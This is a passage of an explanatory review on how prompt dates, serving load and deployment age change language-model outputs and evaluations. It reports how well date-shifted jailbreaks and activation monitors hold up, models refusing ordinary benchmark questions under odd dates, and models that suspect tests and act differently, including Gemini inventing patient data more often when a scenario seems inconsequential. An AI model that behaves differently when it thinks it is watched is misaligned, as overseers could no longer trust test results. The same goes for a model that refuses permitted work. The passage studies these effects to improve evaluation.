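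There were about 3.7 million date strings to search, covering the years 0000 to 9999 and including impossible dates such as 31 February. The team adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method previously used to find text that makes models misbehave. At each step, the program uses the gradient to roughly estimate how much every possible date would change the output. It shortlists the 1,024 most promising dates, runs the model on up to 512 of them, and moves to the one with the largest effect. If it stops making progress, it jumps to a very different date. The team used 32 questions for the search, another 32 to choose a damaging date, and 96 unseen questions to measure the drop in accuracy. As a check, they also tested dates that the search had picked without using accuracy.

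Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on MMLU when the date in the prompt was 17 January 3846, and 28.1 points on GSM8K when it was 1 May 1342. Llama 3.2 3B lost 20.8 points on IFEval with the date 28 September 1963, and 18.8 points on MMLU with 25 February 1941. No one would expect these dates in normal use.

Most of the new errors came from refusals, not lost knowledge. Of the 41 answers that Llama 3.2 newly got wrong under two dates in 1963, 25 were refusals, often with no explanation. In six others, the response questioned the date before answering, which broke an IFEval rule. For example, one instruction banned commas, and the remark about the date contained several. For Llama 3.1, the team's search for phrases typical of refusals matched 33 of the 36 answers that became wrong under the date in 3846.

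The line stating the training cutoff contributes to the problem. Changing Llama 3.2's stated cutoff from December 2023 to 1900 eliminated the loss on MMLU and reduced the loss on IFEval from 20.8 to 5.2 points. But an implausible year isn't enough to cause the refusals. Llama 3.1 lost more than a third of the MMLU questions under 17 January 3846 but lost nothing under 14 July of that year. Testing only one day in each year would have missed this difference.

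Computers that lose their clock settings often report 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000. The team tested both dates because they are more likely to occur in practice than a date in 3846. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −6.2 and +5.2 points, much as it did under random dates.

### Safety measurements under different dates

Zahran and colleagues also measured three safety-related outcomes. The first was whether stored jailbreaks, prompts that had got a model to comply with a harmful request, still worked when the date was changed. The second was how often models refused harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The third was the accuracy of activation monitors, small classifiers that use a model's internal signals to flag harmful prompts. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B. Its monitor figures are for the simpler of two classifier types.

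| Outcome | At the reference date | Baseline and random dates, 2024–2026 | 28 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored jailbreaks that still work | 100% (by selection) | 68–85% | 34% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6% | 6–9% | 18% |
| Harmless prompts flagged by the monitor | 1.0% | 0.8–1.3% | 11.6% |
| Harmful prompts missed by the monitor | 2.4% | 1.4–2.6% | 0.5% |

The first row includes only the 786 prompts that had worked under 26 April 2026, so a new date could turn successes into failures but could not reveal new successes. The fall to between 68 and 85 percent therefore doesn't mean the model is safer on other days. More than half of the stored jailbreaks (54.3 percent) failed under at least one of eight random dates, but only 2.5 percent failed under all eight. A developer who retries an old jailbreak once and sees it fail has little reason to think the problem is gone.

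The date mattered less for the harmless prompts, which the team did not select by outcome. No date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often any of the six models refused them. The models' refusal rates on 100 unsafe prompts didn't change significantly either, although small effects could go undetected in samples of this size.

The monitor was less stable than the middle column suggests. Under the eight dates that most changed Llama 3.2's output, the monitor missed 3.7 to 4.4 percent of harmful prompts instead of 2.4 percent. These dates cluster in mid-December 2024 and mid-January, so they are closer to two observations than eight. Still, anyone who sets a monitor's threshold under one date should check it under others.

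### Most evaluation records omit the date

None of the eleven evaluation programs in the team's audit fixes the date by default, so anyone repeating an old test has to find out which date it used. None records that date as a separate field. The lm-evaluation-harness and lighteval can save the full prompt if the user asks, the Open LLM Leaderboard keeps it in restricted logs, and HELM keeps it in a cache. The other seven don't save the prompt that the template produces.

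The time of a run doesn't reliably show which date was in the prompt, because some software inserts an old fallback date. The researchers' code may not show it either. Of the 16 papers the team checked, three had released code that can set a fixed date, but none of the three mentions this in its text. The omission probably matters little for the published averages. An analysis of which questions a model fails is harder to repeat, because several percent of the failed questions may be different the next day.

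### The "winter break" of December 2023

The idea that the date could change a model's behaviour had already drawn attention in late 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. They said it gave shorter answers and sometimes told them to do the work themselves. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December.

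Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, sent GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request many times, with a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December. Willison, a software developer, quoted the results on his blog. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers in each group. A t-test gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, so random variation between answers is very unlikely to explain the difference of about 5 percent.

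TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break'* mentioned one successful reproduction of the result, but the researcher Ian Arawjo failed to reproduce it. A failed reproduction is weak evidence against the effect if the sample is small. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters across individual answers. With 80 answers per group instead of 477, a test would detect a real difference of 212 characters only a little more than half the time.

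The larger problem is that Lynch compared only two months, using one request. His p-value suggests that those two prompts produced answers of different average length, but not that December was the cause, because answers for June and October might have differed just as much. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed, but that such a small effect could also be due to chance. Semafor called the hypothesis unproven at the time, and Fortune (2024) still listed an unexplained glitch as an alternative two months later. A 5 percent difference in length would also do little to explain why the model refused some tasks.

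The 2026 studies make Lynch's basic observation more believable because they show that changing only the date can change a model's answers. In tests by Zahran and colleagues, answers to the same question under two ordinary dates differed in length by 5 to 27 percent on average, depending on the model. These percentages measure the size of each difference but not its direction, so they can't be compared directly with Lynch's difference between two averages.

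The evidence for a winter break is much weaker. For the two Llama models, the month explains much of how far a date shifts the output, and January and December dates shift Llama 3.2's output most. But January may stand out because it is half a year from the July baseline, or because it is next to the December 2023 cutoff printed in the prompt. For Mistral Small and gpt-oss, the year matters more than the month. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no dates that lowered accuracy for models in general, but they did not measure length. Neither team tested GPT-4 Turbo, so its supposed winter break remains unconfirmed.

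## What models believe about the present, and how they recognise a false date

Changing the date in a prompt can change a model's answer even if the model ignores what the date means. But someone who puts next year's date into a test wants to know how the model will behave next year, and will learn little if the model treats the date as fiction.

A model can act on a different date from the one it is told. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked in January 2026 whether 2027 was next year, it said no, gave the date correctly as 15 January 2026, and then corrected itself. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the same mistake, while Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly. These are single answers, but Claude evidently had access to the right date when it gave the wrong answer. A model's "belief" about the date is shorthand for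 the year it assumes in its answers, which can vary from one answer to the next.

### The stated year and the implied year

The clearest measurements come from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They measured the year a model treats as current in two ways. One is the *stated year*, which is the year a model names when asked, averaged over ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

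The *implied year* comes from grammar. If a model continues "In 1960 there" with "was", it places 1960 in the past. The team repeated this for each year in a range and took the first year *y* for which

P(was, were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are, will | "In *y* there").

They measured the implied year in 13 base models, which have gone through pre-training (the main stage, on a very large body of text) but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The implied year differed from the training cutoff year by ten months on average. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. For Llama 3.2 3B, whose data ends in December 2023, the implied year was 2022.

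The implied year seems to come directly from the training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so the team could count how often each year appears with each tense. The second stage of pre-training used different text. In that stage, the year implied by these counts rose, and the models' implied years also rose by two years.

The stated year, by contrast, depends on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations. Before its assistant training, the smaller OLMo 2 model named years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After fine-tuning, it always said 2023, the year its data ended. Repeating the fine-tuning with 200 added to every year in the examples made the model say 2223. Repeating it without any examples that contained years made the model consistently say 2021. Fine-tuning therefore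 teaches the model to commit to one year, and the years in the examples influence which one.

The results were less clear when the team asked OLMo 2 models factual questions about 18 recurring events, such as the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave a real but outdated answer 81 percent of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54 percent of the time and gave an answer that was current at the cutoff only 25 percent of the time.

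Models also tend to place their own training cutoff too early. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the date Anthropic publishes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was 19 months early. One likely reason is that people keep writing about events long after they happen, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. A model that places its cutoff too early will probably also place the current date too early.

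### Why a new date in the prompt changes only one of them

Van Adrichem's team tried to move both years at once in the smaller OLMo 2 model. They used a system prompt that gave the current year, fine-tuning on shifted years, and direct edits to the weights.

| Method | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt (351 target years, 1900–2250) | Correct for 94.6% of targets | Correct for 1.7% |
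| Fine-tuning on shifted years (8 targets) | Within one year every time | Correct once |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year (8 targets) | Correct every time | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the implied year (8 targets) | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years every time |

The result in the first row is for a version that the team fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. Without that fine-tuning, the model stated the right year about half the time.

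The two years are hard to update together because the network computes them differently. In the larger OLMo 2 model, the team found a single direction in the internal activity, at the last token of the year, that controls the choice of tense. Copying its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another changes the verb's tense to fit the first year. They found no common mechanism for the stated year. The parts of the network that mattered changed with the wording of the question, and the most influential token often had nothing to do with time.

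The 1.7 percent figure may overstate how rigid the implied year is in practice. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 under all 351 prompts, so it could have matched at most 12 targets, or 3.4 percent. Most targets were years when nobody will use the model, such as 1950 or 2200. When the prompt gave 2029, six years after the cutoff, the implied year became 2029. The experiment shows that a prompt cannot shift the year implied by this model's grammar by a century, but it is weaker evidence that a model whose data ends in 2023 keeps writing as if it were 2023 when told that it is 2026.

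Other models varied widely. Three Qwen 3.5 models from Alibaba always stated the year in the prompt, but their implied years matched it for only 0.6, 1.1 and 53.3 percent of targets. Google's Gemma 3 4B matched the prompt's year more often in its implied year (40 percent) than in its stated year (23 percent). So evaluators can't confirm that a simulated date has worked just by asking the model for the date, because the rest of its output may not follow it. The team did not test whether the implied year affects decisions, such as whether an assistant treats an invoice dated 2026 as overdue or as a mistake.

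### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Three days later, Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported that the model would not accept what year it was in a test by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access. According to Karpathy's account, quoted in *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, he showed the model articles and images from 2025. It called them all fake, claimed he had generated them with AI, and cited small details in search thumbnails as proof. He then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

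Diplo's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes the episode to training data that ended in 2024 and the lack of an internet connection. Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model was keeping to the date it was given, and the episode is weak evidence of a belief stored in its weights. On either explanation, the model's rejection of the evidence is striking, since a user with no special access to the prompt could not correct the date until the model found the evidence with its own tool.

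An earlier Gemini model made a milder version of the same error. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the model's reasoning attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised but then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

A stale prompt is a less likely explanation for later reports about Gemini 3. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from the model's reasoning on questions about current events. The prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the model took this as further evidence that someone was testing it with a made-up future. It suspected that the search results were simulated too, but decided to answer as if everything were real. The user found its answers nearly always reasonable, and the answers alone would not have revealed its suspicion.

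All of these accounts are anecdotes. People share the conversations that surprise them, and none of the accounts records how many ordinary conversations contain such doubts. The measurements by van Adrichem's team don't provide that figure either, because they show which year a model favours, not how often it rejects a correct date.

### A simulated month and a real date in the same prompt

In September 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, found that OpenAI's server gave GPT-5 models the real date, which conflicted with the simulation's start date of 10 August 2026. Andon Labs had fixed the start date so that later models could take the same test, and had set it in the future so that those models wouldn't soon know about events after it.

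In one run, GPT-5-mini noticed that 10 August 2026 conflicted with its system date of 17 September 2025 and considered asking whether to simulate starting from the later date. Andon Labs reported that once the model knew it was in a simulation, it began to question other parts of the scenario. For example, it remarked that the simulation seemed simplified, since suppliers would accept payment details by email and deliver the goods, and it expected the simulation to deduct a daily fee automatically. The model could use this knowledge in its plans, although Andon Labs had meant it to act as if it were running a real business.

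A conflict between dates doesn't always lead this far. In the four-model comparison in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, from February 2026, GPT-5-mini was the only model that kept the injected date, and its output didn't mention a simulation. The dates there differed by six days, compared with almost eleven months in the earlier case.

The other three models reported no ambiguity, and Gemini 3 Pro put its confidence at 100 percent. They may still not have believed the developer's date, because the developer had told them to "behave as though" it were 6 February, and a model can obey that instruction while regarding the date as pretence. The comparison also doesn't show whether all four models received a conflicting date. If Google's server didn't add one, the Gemini models had no conflict to resolve. The developer complained that such a test measures how a model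 handles contradictory dates, when the task was to schedule an appointment.

### Does suspecting a test change behaviour?

Evaluation awareness is a concern because it may change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. When asked, leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' awareness of tests directly and also saw changes in safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

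*SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark that gives models hazardous tasks in chat and as robot controllers. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 percent of episodes were unsafe when the model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the scenes that look most like tests may also be the ones where the danger is most obvious. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the right answer might be to refuse, guessed that it was meant to do the task, and poured the liquid.

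Suspicion can also be associated with worse behaviour. In 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind examined Gemini's full reasoning in three sets of scenarios. In one scenario, the model has to decide whether to invent missing patient data so that a clinic's records are complete before an audit. Gemini acted unethically less often when it took a scenario for a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The team notes that this association does not prove causation. A strange date suggests a simulation at least as readily as a safety test, so evaluators cannot assume that a model will behave better when it notices a false date.

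### If every current date looks fictional

Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *q* of actual tests and a share *r* of real requests. Let its rate of unsafe actions be *u*₁ when it suspects a test and *u*₀ when it doesn't. If the tests otherwise resemble real use,

unsafe rate in use − unsafe rate in tests = (*q* − *r*)(*u*₀ − *u*₁).

The test result is misleading only if both brackets differ from zero. A model that always thinks it is being tested, even in deployment, behaves no differently in the test. Suspicion distorts the result only if it arises more often in one setting than in the other.

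Suppose suspicion of a test causes the whole difference in the DeepSeek figures. A model that reacts only to conflicting dates might suspect a test in 90 percent of simulated-time tests and 10 percent of real requests. Its rate of unsafe actions would then be 25.5 percent in the test and 37.5 percent in real use. A model that treats any date after its training cutoff as fictional would suspect a test 90 percent of the time in both settings. Its rate would be 25.5 percent in both, so the test result would be accurate. If suspicion instead makes a model behave worse, as the Gemini results suggest it might, the model that reacts only to conflicting dates will look more dangerous in the test than it is in use.

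However, the good behaviour of the model that doubts every current date depends on a mistake that may not last. A better search tool, or a line in the system prompt explaining that time has passed, could remove the suspicion and raise the unsafe rate from 25.5 towards 39 percent without any change in the weights. Suspicion could also grow as the current date moves further from the cutoff. If suspicion in real use rose from 10 to 50 percent over two years, the unsafe rate would fall from 37.5 to 31.5 percent. Both changes would be unwanted date dependence, since the date has no bearing on whether the action is safe.

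### Telling the two kinds of model apart

The two kinds of model can look identical in a test like Andon Labs's, where the simulated date contradicts the real one, but they differ when nothing contradicts the date.

| Date in the prompt | Model that doubts all dates after its cutoff | Model that notices only conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff, with nothing to contradict it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
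| Today's date, in ordinary use | Suspects a test | Accepts it |
| A later date, with nothing to contradict it | Suspects a test | Accepts it |
| A later date that contradicts an injected one | Suspects a test | Suspects a test |

Building a prompt for the third row takes some care, which is part of designing tests before release. The first row is also difficult, because Claude Sonnet 4 gives its cutoff as April 2024 and so may treat November 2024 as a future date, although its data runs later. Testers should therefore try several dates on both sides of the published cutoff to find where the model starts to treat the date as doubtful.

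The second row needs records of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a suitable comparison between transcripts the institute collected from real deployments and transcripts from its tests. The institute counts how often models mention a test without being asked, and separately asks them to tell tests from real use. Applied to remarks about the date, the unprompted count would give rough values for *q* and *r*, but it would miss suspicions that never appear in the text. Asking directly can reveal that a model is able to spot tests even if it never mentions them, but not whether it uses that ability when nobody asks.

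Evaluators would also need to compare actions, because a model can express doubt about the date and then behave as usual. If the same risky request gets the same response under all four rows, the model's belief about the date does no harm in that case.

The evidence so far indicates that models differ in whether they treat dates after their training cutoff as fictional. In one run, GPT-5-mini treated 17 September 2025 as the true date, which must fall after its cutoff because OpenAI had already released the model by then. The February 2026 excerpts suggest that Gemini 3 Pro often treated such dates as fictional, although it usually went on to answer normally.

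The two Llama models that Zahran and colleagues studied seem to react to particular odd dates but not to ordinary ones, at least in the text they produce, so they fit neither description neatly. Where a date lowered accuracy by at least 10 points, 11 to 52 percent of their answers contained refusals or remarks about the date. Where a date lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, the share was at most 2 percent on MMLU and GSM8K. Ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026 did not significantly reduce accuracy, although all of them come after the models' cutoff.

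## Hosted models that vary by hour and weekday

A hosted model can answer the same request differently at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m., even with the same weights and the same date in the prompt, because the serving conditions, *s*, have changed.

### What could change during the day

Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that answer quality varies with demand. They cite earlier work that found people used chat systems most during working hours and on weekdays. At busy times, a provider could keep answers fast by shortening prompts, by letting the model choose from fewer tokens, or by sending some requests to a quantized copy of the model, which stores the weights with less precision. Any of these could make the answers worse.

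Load could also change answers without any decision by the provider. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the other requests in a batch affect the numbers the model computes for each one. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When the team repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the returned probabilities fluctuated around their averages. But such small numerical differences should correct wrong answers about as often as they introduce errors, so they are no reason to expect lower average scores at busy hours.

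The firmest evidence of worse answers comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which reports that faults in routing and software lowered the quality of Claude's answers.

| Possible cause | Why it could vary with time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | More requests arrive at busy hours | Outputs change, but a lower average is unproven |
| Routing to different servers | Load and settings decide where a request goes | Anthropic documented a fault |
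| Lower precision to save capacity | A provider might use it only at busy times | Suspected; Anthropic denies lowering quality because of load |
| Software faults | They last from one update to another | Anthropic documented two |

### One physics question, asked for three months

Tschisgale and Wulff looked for periodic variation in a single model's scores on a single question, a medium-difficulty problem from the German Physics Olympiad about two batteries and two light bulbs. The problem lists four statements about how long the bulbs stay lit when connected in different ways, and only the last is correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly selected or left out.

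They gave the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same problem through OpenAI's API ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025, with fixed prompts and a temperature of 1. Technical faults interrupted the collection for about a day in October, which left 6,930 answers. The average score was 0.632, and the standard deviation of individual answers' scores was 0.260. They found no long-term drift in a regression (p = 0.303).

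The team then averaged each group of ten answers, filled the nine missing time points with the overall mean, and searched the resulting 702 scores for cycles. They used Fourier analysis, which treats a series as a sum of waves and measures the strength of the wave at each frequency. A score that rises and falls once a day produces a peak at one cycle per day, while random variation spreads over all frequencies.

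To make the estimates steadier, the team averaged results from overlapping stretches of about 22 days. They also shuffled the order of the scores 1,000 times, which removes any real cycle. They counted a peak as significant if it was higher than 95 percent of the shuffled results at the same frequency.

Six peaks passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. The team reports that these cycles explain 20.3 percent of the variance in the ten-answer averages and together move the score over a range of 0.139, about 14 percent of the full scale.

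### Why a daily rhythm can peak at 21 and 28 hours

None of the six peaks is at 24 hours, but a daily rhythm can still be present if it changes over the week. With time *t* in days, multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one gives

cos(2π*t*) · cos(2π*t*/7) = ½ cos(2π · (6/7)*t*) + ½ cos(2π · (8/7)*t*).

The right-hand side contains two waves, one with a period of 28 hours (6/7 of a cycle per day) and one with a period of 21 hours (8/7 of a cycle per day). These waves drift in and out of step, so the daily swing is larger on some days of the week than on others. Tschisgale and Wulff interpret their 21.0-hour peak as the faster wave and their 30.9-hour peak as a displaced version of the slower one.

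However, the 24-hour peak disappears completely only if the daily pattern cancels out over the week. This happens in the formula because the weekly wave is negative half the time, so hours that are good on some days are bad on others. Office hours would more plausibly produce a daily rhythm that is strong from Monday to Friday and weak at the weekend. If the same daily wave ran on five days and vanished on the other two, the 24-hour peak would have about eight times the power of either neighbouring peak. The missing 24-hour peak therefore fits poorly with an explanation based on working-day demand.

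The team's chart of average scores by weekday and hour seems to show different daily patterns on different days. But each of its 56 cells averages only about 125 answers, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.11 between the highest and lowest cells.

Two other peaks fit the theory poorly. The analysis could distinguish frequencies about 0.046 cycles per day apart, and the 30.9-hour peak is two such steps from where a 28-hour wave should be strongest. The team explains the 9.6-hour peak as a neighbour of a 12-hour wave and says the expected periods are 10.6 and 9.2 hours. But adding one seventh of a cycle per day to two cycles per day gives a period of 11.2 hours, and subtracting it gives 12.9 hours, neither of which is close to 9.6.

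### Chance could produce similar peaks

The analysis tested about 87 frequencies, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the paper describes no correction for multiple tests. About four frequencies should therefore pass the test even if the model has no rhythm. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass about one time in four.

The total variance also suggests that any rhythm is small. Even if the model didn't change, averages of ten answers with a standard deviation of 0.26 per answer should have a variance of about 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The six published powers add up to 0.00139, and if that is 20.3 percent of the total, the total is 0.0069. A real rhythm responsible for a fifth of the variance would have raised the total to about 0.0083. Random error in a variance estimated from 702 scores is about 5 percent, so this comparison could miss a small rhythm but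 should detect one that large.

The 20.3 percent figure also conflicts with the amplitudes published beside it. A wave that rises and falls by *A* around its average has a variance of *A*²/2. The six amplitudes range from 0.0144 to 0.0165, and their variances add up to 0.0007, about 10 percent of the total variance. The paper gets twice that share because it adds the squared amplitudes without halving them.

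The percentage may follow correctly from the powers, and the amplitudes may be wrong. The published amplitudes are the square roots of the powers, but the SciPy routine the team used can report a wave's power as *A*²/2, which would make the true amplitudes about 40 percent larger. The noise level supports this reading. If the powers were *A*², ordinary sampling noise would average about 0.00023 at every frequency, which is as strong as the six peaks, so none of the peaks should have passed the test.

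Even on that more favourable reading, 20.3 percent doesn't measure the strength of a rhythm, because the power at each frequency includes noise. Noise alone would average about 0.00012 and would exceed about 0.00021 at one frequency in twenty. The weakest of the six peaks has a power of 0.000207. Six frequencies that barely reached the one-in-twenty level by chance would appear to explain about 18 percent of the variance. So a model whose behaviour never changed would be expected to produce about as many peaks of about the same strength. The team has released its data and code, so others can check these calculations against the full series.

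The study still puts an upper limit on the size of any simple daily rhythm in this case. Its test would almost certainly have detected a steady 24-hour wave that moved the score by 0.03 in each direction. The limit could be different for other tasks and models.

The team also did not measure server load, so even a clear rhythm would not have shown its cause. They acknowledge this and call their explanation an interpretation. If OpenAI's server added the date to the prompt, that could have caused differences between days, but not an 8.6-hour cycle, because the date changes only once a day.

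### Faults that providers have documented

The routing fault at Anthropic began on 5 August 2025, when about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The misrouted share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of Sunday 31 August, so weekday demand doesn't explain the peak.

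Such a fault is hard to see in an average. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests lowers the overall score by 0.16 points, which no ordinary benchmark would detect, and misrouting 16 percent lowers it by 3.2 points. Individual users could fare much worse than the average, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period.

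Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in answers to English questions. The other affected the step that picks the most probable tokens, for which Anthropic had used a fast approximate method. A change to the surrounding code exposed a bug that sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

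Anthropic writes that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, and even if it is true, quality could have varied with load by accident. Batches usually grow when more requests arrive, so a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes could be more common at some hours than others. Anthropic reports no hourly pattern for this bug.

The company's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the routing fault began.

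A fault can also lie in the product around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three product changes that did not affect the API. One change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce waiting times, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Another, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. This instruction lowered results by 3 percent on one test in a broader set run later, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

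The third change depended on elapsed time. From 26 March to 10 April, a session that had been idle for more than an hour resumed without most of the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Testers who ran each session without a break or called the API directly would never have triggered the bug.

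OpenAI has disclosed less about a similar case. On 15 May 2026, it began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users, and it declared the problem resolved about 32 hours later. The timeline in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), which copies OpenAI's status updates, gives no cause.

### The search for a replication

No direct replication of the GPT-4o study seems to exist yet. The closest follow-up, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 models on about 100 short tasks, such as decoding words and identifying birds. Most of the models were run every day from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores went up and down with no consistent trend, and some models changed places in the ranking.

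These results can't confirm a daily cycle, because every run started at 2 a.m. Eastern time. They are also weak evidence for a weekly cycle, because two weeks contain only two or three of each weekday. Chance could explain much of the movement, since a score of around 70 percent on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of up to 4.6 points if every answer is an independent draw. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which swapped places, averaged 73 and 72 percent.

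In a July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell between the 26th and the 27th, and on the 29th OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the drop and the change are connected. But the score on the 26th was the model's highest of the trial, and a record score is likely to be followed by a lower one even if nothing changes.

Other long-running measurements have found sudden changes. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on one prediction task and traced a large one-day jump in error to a change of endpoint, the address to which users send requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent short requests to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, they detected 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years of monitoring, or roughly one per endpoint per year. Their method doesn't show whether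 the weights, the hidden prompt or the hardware changed.

Testers can also mistake a change in their own methods for a change in the service. In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, Joshi (2026) tested one model name twice on the same day with two versions of a chess-based test. The model's result relative to random guessing differed by 0.043 between the versions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.067. Six parts of the set-up differed, so the comparison doesn't identify which one mattered.

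Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over at least one full week, ideally with a test every hour. This adds little work if a tester would have sent the same number of requests anyway, and it helps keep a short fault or a regular cycle from skewing the average. The tester still needs more answers, though. The average of ten answers to Tschisgale and Wulff's physics question has a standard error of 0.08, which is larger than any daily cycle their data plausibly allow.

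To find the cause of a rhythm, they propose running the same tests on models from several providers and on a model hosted locally, where no other users share the machine. With an open model, both comparisons could use the same published weights. But Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that providers offering the same open model can differ considerably in speed, maximum input length and error handling. Their data came from their own company's service and did not establish whether the answers were equally good. A rhythm that appeared at one provider but not on the local machine would suggest that the service caused it, and recording response times alongside the scores would help show whether load was responsible.

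## How systems change with time since deployment

Unlike a routing fault or a daily rhythm, which comes and goes, some changes build up for as long as a system is in use. People call at least four of these "ageing". The world can become less like the training data while the model stays the same. The provider can replace the model with a newer version. Stored memory, or the transcript of a long task, can grow. The developer can keep updating the weights with data from users.

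A system can change as it ages without responding to its age. A car's brakes wear down with driving, but nothing in them measures how old the car is. A dashboard that shows a service reminder twelve months after the sale does respond to the car's age.

| Kind of ageing | What changes | Does the original test still describe the system? | Does the system respond to its age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing world | The requests and the right answers | Yes, for the requests it covered, if their right answers are the same | No |
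| Replaced version | The weights, all at once | Only for customers who stay on the tested snapshot | No |
| Accumulated memory | The notes or transcript in the input | Only for a memory like the one in the test | Usually not, but dated entries make it possible |
| Weights updated in use | The weights, a little at a time | Until the updates change the tested behaviour | Not because of the updates themselves |

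### The world moves away from a fixed model

A model can be perfectly time-invariant and still do worse every month, because time invariance concerns the answers to the same request. If *p*ₜ(*x*) is the share of requests in month *t* that are *x*, and *a*ₜ(*x*) is the probability of an acceptable answer, the average score is

score(*t*) = Σ *p*ₜ(*x*) · *a*ₜ(*x*).

Suppose a coding assistant correctly answers 90 percent of questions about older software libraries, but only 60 percent of questions about libraries released after its training. If questions about new libraries grow from 10 to 40 percent of the total, its overall accuracy falls from 87 to 78 percent, even though it would answer each question as before.

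Researchers call such changes in the world drift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. The group calls it covariate drift when the mix of inputs changes, target drift when the predicted outcome becomes more or less common, and concept drift when the right output for the same input changes, as it does when doctors adopt a new diagnostic threshold. In one of the group's examples, a software update to a mammography scanner changed its images, which tripled the share of patients that an unchanged AI system recalled for further checks.

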